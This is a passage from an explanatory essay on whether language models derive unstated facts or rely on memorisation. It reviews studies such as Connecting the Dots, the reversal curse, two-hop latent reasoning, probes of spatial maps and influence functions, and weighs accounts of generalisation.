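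Kassner and colleagues tested versions of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, that had learned from ordinary text. The models' answers about which countries share a border agreed in both directions in 152 of 154 cases. Their answers about which of two countries is larger agreed in only 54 of 153, and only 23 of those 54 were correct. The researchers point out that an encyclopedia article on a country always names its neighbours but never lists all the countries smaller than it. We would expect memorisation to produce this contrast. But both models are tiny by present standards, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

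### Naming a city from its distances

If a city is 16,900 km from Sydney, it lies somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distances from a few other places will usually determine where. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could locate a city this way when the distances were spread across separate training documents, none of which named the city.

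The researchers invented labels such as "City 50337" for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, giving its distance and direction from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not succeed by naming a close neighbour. They also added random errors to the distances so that they would not exactly match published figures.

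Ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. Random guessing among the five cities would be right 20% of the time, and would require knowing which five they were. All five are large and famous, though, so a general tendency to name famous cities would have helped. The models could also use what they had inferred. When choosing between a local food and foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the local food an average probability of 57%.

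The models seem to have made the inference during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, it essentially failed. They did not let it write out its reasoning, which would presumably have helped.

In another task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions from input-output pairs alone. It could then often write a function's definition, such as x + 14, although no training example contained one. It also did well with less familiar functions, such as x + 883. It had more trouble combining functions, with accuracy only 6 percentage points above the baseline when it had to apply one function to the result of another, and 20 points when it had to add or subtract them.

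The evidence can also be spread across many documents. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Models trained on single tosses were not very accurate when asked for the probability of heads, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently put more probability on 80% than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on.

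GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Still, Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and their training data were unusually focused. The results show that a language model can learn a fact about the world that no training document states, but this took about 5,000 documents about one city's position. A corpus may well contain that many clues about Paris, but it will not contain that many about the deputy harbour master. The facts that models can infer this way are therefore likely to be about subjects that people write about a great deal.

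### The reversal curse

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund and colleagues found that language models often cannot answer the reversed question, a failure they named the reversal curse.

"The Reversal Curse" reports fine-tuning GPT-3 on statements about 30 invented celebrities that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each statement appeared in 30 different wordings. The model then gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that contained the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of questions that contained the name. For another 30 celebrities, the training statements put the name first. The model then answered 50.0% of questions correctly when they contained the name and 0.0% when they contained the description.

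Given a description from the second set, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Using larger models, more facts or extra examples of facts stated in both orders did not help.

One possible explanation is that GPT-style models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A training step on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" therefore makes the film's title more probable after the director's name, but does not make the name more probable after the title.

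The same asymmetry appears with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got the right answer 79% of the time. When they asked for the famous children of the parents it had named, it was right 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Llama models showed the same pattern without having been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, as GPT-4 might have been.

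A larger corpus does not remove the problem, which *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes to Zipf's law. People state common facts in every order, but some rare facts will always appear in only one. The researchers found that also training on the same text backwards, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions. The type of model also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

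These remedies may not give a model a more general understanding of a fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) used four reversal tests to study models that learn by filling in blanks. The models answered reversed questions only if training had explicitly required them to predict the entity being asked for. Even then, they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a fact learned in both directions takes up as much space as two unrelated facts.

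A model is sometimes right not to reverse a statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so a careless test can give high scores to models that reverse too much. For example, "a mammal is a whale" does not follow from "a whale is a mammal". BERT reversed nearly everything, so it would have scored very well on such a test.

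The reversal curse is evidence against the view that models routinely work out the consequences of what they read. It is also evidence against a simple account of memorisation, because the corpus does state the fact that a reversed question asks for, only in a different order, and the model still fails. The model evidently stores something closer to a habit of continuing certain texts than to a database entry that can be looked up from either side. But models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so they do not lack the logic.

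### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" requires recalling that John Lennon performed it and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. A model that writes out its reasoning can do this in two ordinary steps of recall. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps inside the network.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples and gave one partner in each a birthplace. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on documents that stated the marriage and the birthplace separately. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included questions that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with their answers. They then tested the models on the same kind of question about the other 243 couples.

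The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine assigned the correct city about the same probability as a random city.

One possible reason is that information passes through a network's layers in one direction, so the network has to look up facts in the right order. If the fact about Russ's spouse is stored in a later layer than the fact about her birthplace, the network identifies her too late to look up where she was born. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, and the models still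 failed.

Models could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their main training. For instance, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

A model may answer the question about "Imagine" correctly without combining separate facts, because many documents mention the song, Lennon and Ono together. Failures with invented facts may come from the fine-tuning rather than a general inability to combine facts.

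In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt avoided both problems by using real facts in unlikely combinations. For example, he asked models which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). The models had to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would have scored less than 5%.

| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
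|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on chains of four facts. The scores for the two newer models come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers add no information but let the network do more computation before it answers, much like the repeated "Let me think." in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on chains of two facts and Opus 4 scored 17%. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

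Models are much better at recalling two separate facts than at using one fact to find another. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the sum right in all 128 attempts. The question had been public for almost three years, so a training document might have contained the answer, but the models also scored 85.7% and 89.0% on new questions, mostly of the same kind. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such facts, they scored only 7.3% and 36.0%.

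Newer models can sometimes derive an unstated fact in a single step, and they are much better at it than GPT-4 was. They still often fail, even though the underlying facts are mostly famous. A model that answers immediately cannot be relied on to work out what follows from two facts it knows, which is another reason to treat answers with long written reasoning separately.

### An ability that comes and goes during training

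*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model generalises steadily better as its training continues. The study uses OLMo3, an open model whose developers publish its training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

One of their tests gave the model about 90 answers by an unnamed historical figure, such as that he travels under the name "Wolf" and has a dog called Blondi. The model had to recognise him as Adolf Hitler and then answer questions the prompt did not cover, such as his doctor's name. After 2 trillion tokens of training, the 32-billion-parameter version identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

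Each figure had only five such questions, although the researchers sampled 200 answers to each, so a swing of 75 percentage points could come from about four questions. The doctor's name is also very probably in the corpus, so this test measures whether the model can connect what it has read, not whether it can derive a new fact.

Another test, with many more questions, showed the same instability. The prompt contained sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the sequence. A model could either do the sum or continue the count. OLMo3-32B answered 81% correctly after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

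Wen and colleagues also repeated two of the tasks from *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuning different checkpoints on distances from an unnamed city or on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. Here too, the ability to name the city or the function appeared and disappeared across checkpoints. If they had tested a single checkpoint, they could have concluded either that the model makes such inferences or that it doesn't, depending on which one they chose.

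The most relevant test of factual accuracy measured whether a model could tell true claims from merely plausible ones. The prompt contained examples that were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were either surprising truths (a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there) or common misconceptions, so a model that judged by what sounds right would do badly. Accuracy rose and fell as training continued, so the model did not steadily get better at separating the true from the plausible. This fits evidence from TruthfulQA that much of the improvement on misconceptions comes from tuning after the main training.

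Random noise does not seem to explain the swings. On ten ordinary sets of questions, accuracy was stable throughout training. One further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for a limited number of parameters, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. In a small experiment that supports this, they continued training on text chosen to favour one or the other, and the model's behaviour on the counting test settled in that direction.

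Larger models generalised more often, though they were also unstable on harder tasks. The tests were designed to elicit a wrong pattern, so ordinary questions would probably show less instability. All the checkpoints came from the main training, before the later stages that turn a model into a product. Even so, the results make it risky to conclude from one test at one point in training that a model can or cannot generalise.

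### How to subtract educated guesses

A model can often guess a fact about a real person from the name alone. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have memorised her birthplace or inferred it from her Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers, or 42%, probably relied on such shortcuts. They also thought GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts, because few people looked up their subjects on Wikipedia.

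They use several checks to separate memory from guessing:

- They reword the question. An answer counts as confident only if it is among the model's three most probable answers for at least five wordings.
- They ask about invented people. If a model confidently gives South Korea as the country of someone with a made-up Korean name, it must be using the name, because it cannot have memorised anything about that person.
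- They look for cues in the question. A subject's name may contain the answer, or a phrase such as "was born in" may make "London" likely whoever the subject is.
- They check how popular each subject is, using Wikipedia page views.

The researchers found only 191 facts that passed all their tests for exact recall in GPT-2 XL, and 601 in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. These numbers are not estimates of how much the models know, because the researchers used strict criteria to collect clean examples and did not try to classify every fact.

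One can use invented names to correct a score for guessing. Suppose a model gives the right nationality for 80% of a group of real people. Now replace each name with an invented one of similar origin, and count how often the model's answer would have been right for the original person. If this happens 50% of the time, and guessing works equally well for people the model does and does not know about, then

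share remembered = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 60%.

The model guesses the nationality of the other 40% and gets half of them right, which accounts for the remaining 20 percentage points. The assumption may fail if famous people have more or less typical names than obscure ones. A simpler check is to ask the model about people whose names suggest the wrong nationality, such as a Brazilian called Schmidt. A model that relied on the name would answer "German".

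Educated guesses count as generalisation, so attributing the whole 80% to memorisation overstates its share by 20 points. But those 20 points do not show that the model worked out the person's nationality from evidence about that person. It would be just as confident about many people for whom the guess is wrong.

### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, a model can prove something that nobody had proved before. If a problem was still open in 2026, a model whose corpus had been collected by then cannot have memorised the solution. It could guess whether the statement is true, with an even chance of being right, but it could not guess a proof several pages long. The proof's correctness does not depend on how many documents agree with it, and other people can check it line by line, or with a program if someone writes it in a formal language.

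It is again hard to show that the answer was missing from the training data. A problem listed as open may have been solved in an old paper under another name, without the list's editors knowing. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. Finding these papers was useful, but the model did not derive the solutions itself. A proof counts as derived by the model only after its logic has been checked and specialists have searched the literature for an earlier solution.

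A proof can be new even if it relies on published definitions, theorems and techniques, as mathematicians' proofs usually do. A language model may have memorised every theorem it cites and still have derived the conclusion, just as it can work out which of two cities is further north from two memorised latitudes. The proof is good evidence of generalisation if nobody had combined those pieces in that way before.

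Finding such a proof also differs from closed-book recall because the model can write out a long chain of reasoning, try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text the model is working from, so it avoids having to combine facts inside the network, which models have difficulty doing. Reasoning cannot derive an arbitrary fact such as the harbour master's birthday, so a model that proves a new theorem may still get that fact wrong.

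## What must an explanation by generalisation account for?

A language model that correctly answers a question whose answer no document states has generalised, by definition. That describes the result but not how the model reached it. A useful explanation should also predict which unstated truths a model will get right and which it will get wrong. It has to fit these findings:

- Models get some unstated truths right, as when GPT-3.5 named a city from its distances to other cities.
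- They fail on others that follow just as simply, such as the reverse of a statement they have learned.
- Their accuracy on arbitrary facts depends on how often the corpus states them.
- Small models trained on contradictory mathematics can favour correct solutions over scattered errors, but not over errors that all follow one false rule.
- When asked about a rare subject, models often give a fluent false answer, such as an invented birthday.

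Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and a model could use more than one. For example, it might add two numbers by carrying out a procedure, but guess a person's birthplace from similar names.

### Returning what was stored for something similar

A lookup table needs an exact match, but a looser system could group inputs by shared features and return what it had stored for the closest group. As Yetman recounts, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this *approximate retrieval*, and Walid Saba compares language models to "fuzzy hash tables", which work this way.

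Yetman's example is an English–French translator that compares words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "chat" for "cat" and "chaton" for "kitten", but has no entry for "kitty". The table adds two more words to show where the method fails.

| New word | Letter pairs | Shared with "cat" (ca, at) | Shared with "kitten" (ki, it, tt, te, en) | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitty | ki, it, tt, ty | None | 3 of 4 | chaton (right) |
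| kite | ki, it, te | None | 3 of 3 | chaton (wrong) |
| puss | pu, us, ss | None | None | No match |

The translator translates a new word correctly without having any rule of translation. It also translates "kite" as if it were "kitten", and this is the better match by its own measure.

Approximate retrieval fits much of the list. A question about the deputy harbour master's birthday resembles thousands of questions about other people's birthdays, so the system returns someone else's birthday in the right format. The more often a corpus states a fact, the more likely the system is to have stored it. If the system groups sentences by how they begin, it will also have trouble with reversed questions, which begin with the end of the original sentence. It can favour correct solutions over scattered errors, because correct solutions to similar problems resemble one another. Errors that follow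 one false rule also resemble one another, so the system would favour them just as much as correct solutions.

Exact calculation is much harder to explain this way. Even if a corpus contained 15 trillion different sums of two ten-digit numbers, one for each of its tokens, the closest stored pair would typically differ from the pair in the question by about a thousand, and its sum would be off by about as much. The retrieved answer would then have the right leading digits but the wrong last few. A system could instead retrieve the sum of each pair of digits and carry the ones, but then it would be following a procedure and using retrieval only for the individual steps.

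Yetman replies that approximate retrieval still uses internal representations. To sort "kitty" into a group, the translator has to compare it with stored features, and those features already represent something about words. This seems right, but a system that answers from the nearest neighbour may still be far from reasoning, even if it uses representations to find that neighbour. The translator represents letter pairs and nothing about animals, which is why it fails on "kite".

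Yetman describes a study in which BERT, an older language model, had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. BERT relied partly on a shallow feature, the words the sentences shared, and treated a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words. By that rule, "the lawyer paid the doctor" implies "the doctor paid the lawyer". BERT did well on common tests, where this shortcut usually works, but failed on a test designed so that the shortcut would not work. An explanation by generalisation must therefore account for which features a model compares and what it does with a match.

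### Storing rules because they take less space

In 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail from an image, and software fills in plausible values when it displays the picture. On this account, a language model keeps the gist of its corpus and fills in the rest.

Better predictions mean shorter encodings. The link is exact, and Yetman credits it to Delétang and colleagues, among others. A model with limited room should therefore tend to store rules rather than lists. For example, on a clock with 100 hours, 70 + 50 makes 20. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of hours, and each sum takes about 6.6 bits, so a full table needs about 66,000 bits. The rule "add, and subtract 100 if the result reaches 100" needs very few bits.

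Rules with exceptions can also save space. In the earlier example, a surname that indicated nationality with 70% reliability saved 4.4 bits per person. If the association takes 30 bits to store, it saves space overall once the corpus mentions seven people with that surname. No similar rule helps with birth dates. The compression account therefore predicts that models will generalise where many cases share a pattern and depend on repetition where they do not.

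Generalisation also explains fluent errors well. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the meaningful words in texts with random nonsense words and asked language models to translate the result into English. They kept the word order, numerals, endings such as "-ed" and small words such as "the". One text was an ESPN report on an American football player, which they tested on the day it appeared, so no model could have trained on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which matches the report almost exactly.

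In the same translation, Gemini replaced the Steelers and the Dolphins with the Giants and the Eagles, and changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth". It had restored the features that football reports share but made up the details specific to this report.

Another text was a Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored only the phrase "the Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that models have learned patterns for deblurring text, and that Chiang's comparison is more flattering than he intended. They offer these examples as illustrations and say the full results are forthcoming.

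Direct tests have given the compression account less support. If models stored the shortest description, facts that follow from one another should take up less room. Lu and colleagues mostly found no such reduction, and Basareh and colleagues found one only after unusually thorough tuning. The reversal curse is a similar failure, since storing a fact once and reading it in either direction would take less room than storing it twice. Krestnikov also found that making a false rule harder to describe did not give the correct solutions a larger share of the probability.

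One reason may be that the training loss includes the bits needed to encode the text but not the bits in the parameters. A model with room for a lookup table can therefore reach as low a loss on its training text with the table as with a rule. Only a shortage of room or some other feature of training would push the model towards the rule, and small adjustments to the parameters may never reach the shortest solution.

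Shortage of room cannot be the whole explanation either, because training can favour a general method even when the network has room to memorise the answers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues with a network that learned clock arithmetic. The network first got 100% of its training sums right but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on new sums. It then lost the parts that had stored the individual answers.

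### A map that yields comparisons no one wrote

A model might also generalise by storing facts in a structure that lets it infer others. Someone with a map can work out that one town is north of another without having read a comparison of the two. If a language model stores locations in a similar way, it could answer millions of such questions.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of this kind in Meta's Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the internal activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activations, and tested it on places they had left out of the fitting.

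The researchers measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. For the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. The researchers also predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when newspaper headlines appeared, with R² between 0.75 and 0.89. More flexible probes did little better, so the information was already in a simple form.

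A linear probe gives each city a latitude of the form

latitude = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations for the city's name, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Rome is further north than New York if

w · (a for Rome − a for New York) > 0.

A network that performed this one calculation could compare any two cities whose positions it had learned.

We can estimate how accurate the comparisons would be. If latitudes and errors both follow bell curves, the share of random pairs in the right order is

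1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π.

With an R² of 0.91, about 90% of city pairs would be in the right order by latitude, compared with about 70% for an R² of 0.36. These percentages are only a rough guide because Gurnee and Tegmark's figures combine latitude and longitude. The errors would mostly involve cities at similar latitudes. If latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees and R² is 0.91, a pair 30 degrees apart would be in the right order more than 99% of the time. The chance falls to about 54% for a pair like Rome and New York, which are only about 1.2 degrees apart.

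Some documents remark that Rome is further north than New York, so a model that had memorised them would get this pair right but fail on two obscure towns 30 degrees apart. A model that used a map would get the towns right and Rome and New York wrong.

But a successful probe does not prove that the model contains a map. Llama-2 might store only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn each country's position from its own training data and put every place near the middle of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. The average misplacement error for the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random placement scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call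 this weak evidence that the model itself learned spatial features, since it might instead store which larger, cross-border region each place is in.

Even if the map is there, the model may not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, the network that predicts moves in a board game. A clever enough probe could read the list of moves from the network's activations and work out the board itself, even if the network never did. Yetman compares a probe to someone following the clues in a scavenger hunt. You can probably follow clues that a child can follow, but not necessarily those that an expert can. This is why researchers prefer small linear probes. When a simple probe succeeds, it is more likely that the rest of the network *could* use the information, but this doesn't show that it does.

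Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose response varied with a place's location or an event's date. They consider these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses such features, because nobody had trained the neurons to respond this way. This is better evidence than a probe alone, but a neuron that tracks latitude may help the model predict place names or languages and play no part when it compares two cities. To test whether it plays a part, researchers would have to change the activations for Rome so that its apparent latitude moved south, then check whether the model's answer changed. This kind of experiment succeeded with Othello-GPT.

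### Colours and compass points

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested a learned structure by asking a model to use it. In the colour experiment described earlier, they gave GPT-3 the names and numerical codes of the six primary and secondary colours and of 57 others from one region of the colour space, then asked it to name colours from elsewhere in the space.

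GPT-3 had the right name among its three most probable answers 34% of the time with the real colour codes, 36% with the whole colour space rotated, and 13% with names and codes paired at random. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 19%, 18% and 16%, so it made hardly any use of the colour space's structure.

The colour scores have a less impressive explanation. The scoring accepted part of a name, so "blue" counted as correct for "navy blue", and the six basic colours were always in the prompt. A system that returned the basic colour with the nearest code would therefore earn some credit. Rotation preserves distances, so only random pairing would affect that credit. Patel and Pavlick report lower scores but the same pattern when they required the exact name, so this shortcut may not explain everything.

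Their test with compass points is harder to explain by copying. The prompt showed GPT-3 small grids in which the position of a 1 among zeros stood for a direction. The examples might cover north, east and northeast, and the test south, west and southwest. GPT-3 scored 60% with the normal directions, 61% with rotated ones and 9% with shuffled ones. The word "south" was not among the examples, so the model could not have copied it from them. It must have used what it had learned from text about how the direction words relate to one another.

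A learned structure of this kind explains how models can get unstated truths right. It also explains why frequency matters, since a model still has to learn the position of an obscure place from documents. The structure would not favour truth over a consistent falsehood. If every document swapped France and Japan, the resulting map would be just as orderly as the real one. Such a structure also explains why models might do well with cities and badly with invented composers, because cities have coordinates that support many comparisons, whereas nothing about a composer's name indicates which piece he wrote.

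### Methods learned from worked examples

Doing sums requires a method as well as a way of storing numbers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models learn such methods from documents that demonstrate them. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving linear equations.

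The researchers wanted to know how each answer would have changed if a given document had been missing from the training corpus. Retraining the model for every document would be impossibly expensive, so they estimated the effect with an *influence function*:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x).

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, L(x) is the model's prediction error on document x, and ∇ is how each changes with the parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when one document gets more weight. A document has a large positive influence if learning to predict it also makes the answer more probable.

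They ranked 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, by their influence on each answer. They then searched the most influential documents for the answer itself and, for the slope questions, for a method of finding it.

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
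| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 7.4% comes from two answers. Two out of 40 questions would be 5%, so the percentage is presumably of a smaller total. The larger model's figure is probably lower because its factual questions were more obscure, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

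For the slope questions, the influential documents included a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x, and a multiple-choice exercise with the same formula. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap. When the researchers substituted questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, most of the correlation in influence disappeared. They attribute some of the correlation to the way the steps were set out, but most of it to the method.

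A partial search of the sample found documents with at least one of the required steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents did not rank among the most influential. This is good evidence that the models applied a method and did not depend on stored results.

The main weakness is that 2.5 billion tokens are only a small sample of the corpus. The models might rely on rare documents that contain the exact answers but weren't in the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the documents they did find were relevant, which supports their view. Their estimates also leave out the later tuning and cover only some of the network's parameters. To check the method, they removed influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same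 number of documents at random.

Researchers can further isolate the effect of methods by training models on text that contains only methods. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, which vary with the type of sequence. These sequences contain no facts about the world that could supply the later answers.

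Learned methods explain how models can get sums right that appear in no document, and why they learn a common rule despite scattered errors in the corpus. If every worked example contained the same mistake, a model would learn the mistaken method equally well. Learned methods also help explain failures, because a model that cannot recall a fact when the question is reversed lacks the input the method needs. But no method produces an arbitrary birth date, so this account needs memorisation to explain why a fact's frequency in the corpus matters.

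### Observations that would count against each account

If models answer by approximate retrieval, their accuracy should fall as questions become less similar to anything in the corpus. This explanation would be hard to defend if a model added ten-digit numbers correctly to the last digit, without written steps, and did equally well whether or not its corpus contained a similar sum.

The compression account would be weaker if a model too small to store a list kept storing parts of it when a short rule would predict the same text. The test would need long and carefully tuned training, since Basareh and colleagues found that ordinary tuning can hide a saving. Comparing models of different sizes on the same data would also help, because the need to save space should matter less as spare room grows.

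Researchers could test whether a model uses its map by shifting a city's activations so that a probe places the city 30 degrees further south. If the model still gave the same answers about which cities lie north of that city, the map would not be producing those answers, however accurately a probe could read it.

The decisive way to test which documents a model learned a method from is to remove them and train again. For example, a model could be trained without any document that explains or demonstrates how to find a slope, but with all the documents that only state the slopes of particular lines. If it solved new slope problems as well as a model trained on the full corpus, then models would not need the explanations or demonstrations to learn to solve such problems.
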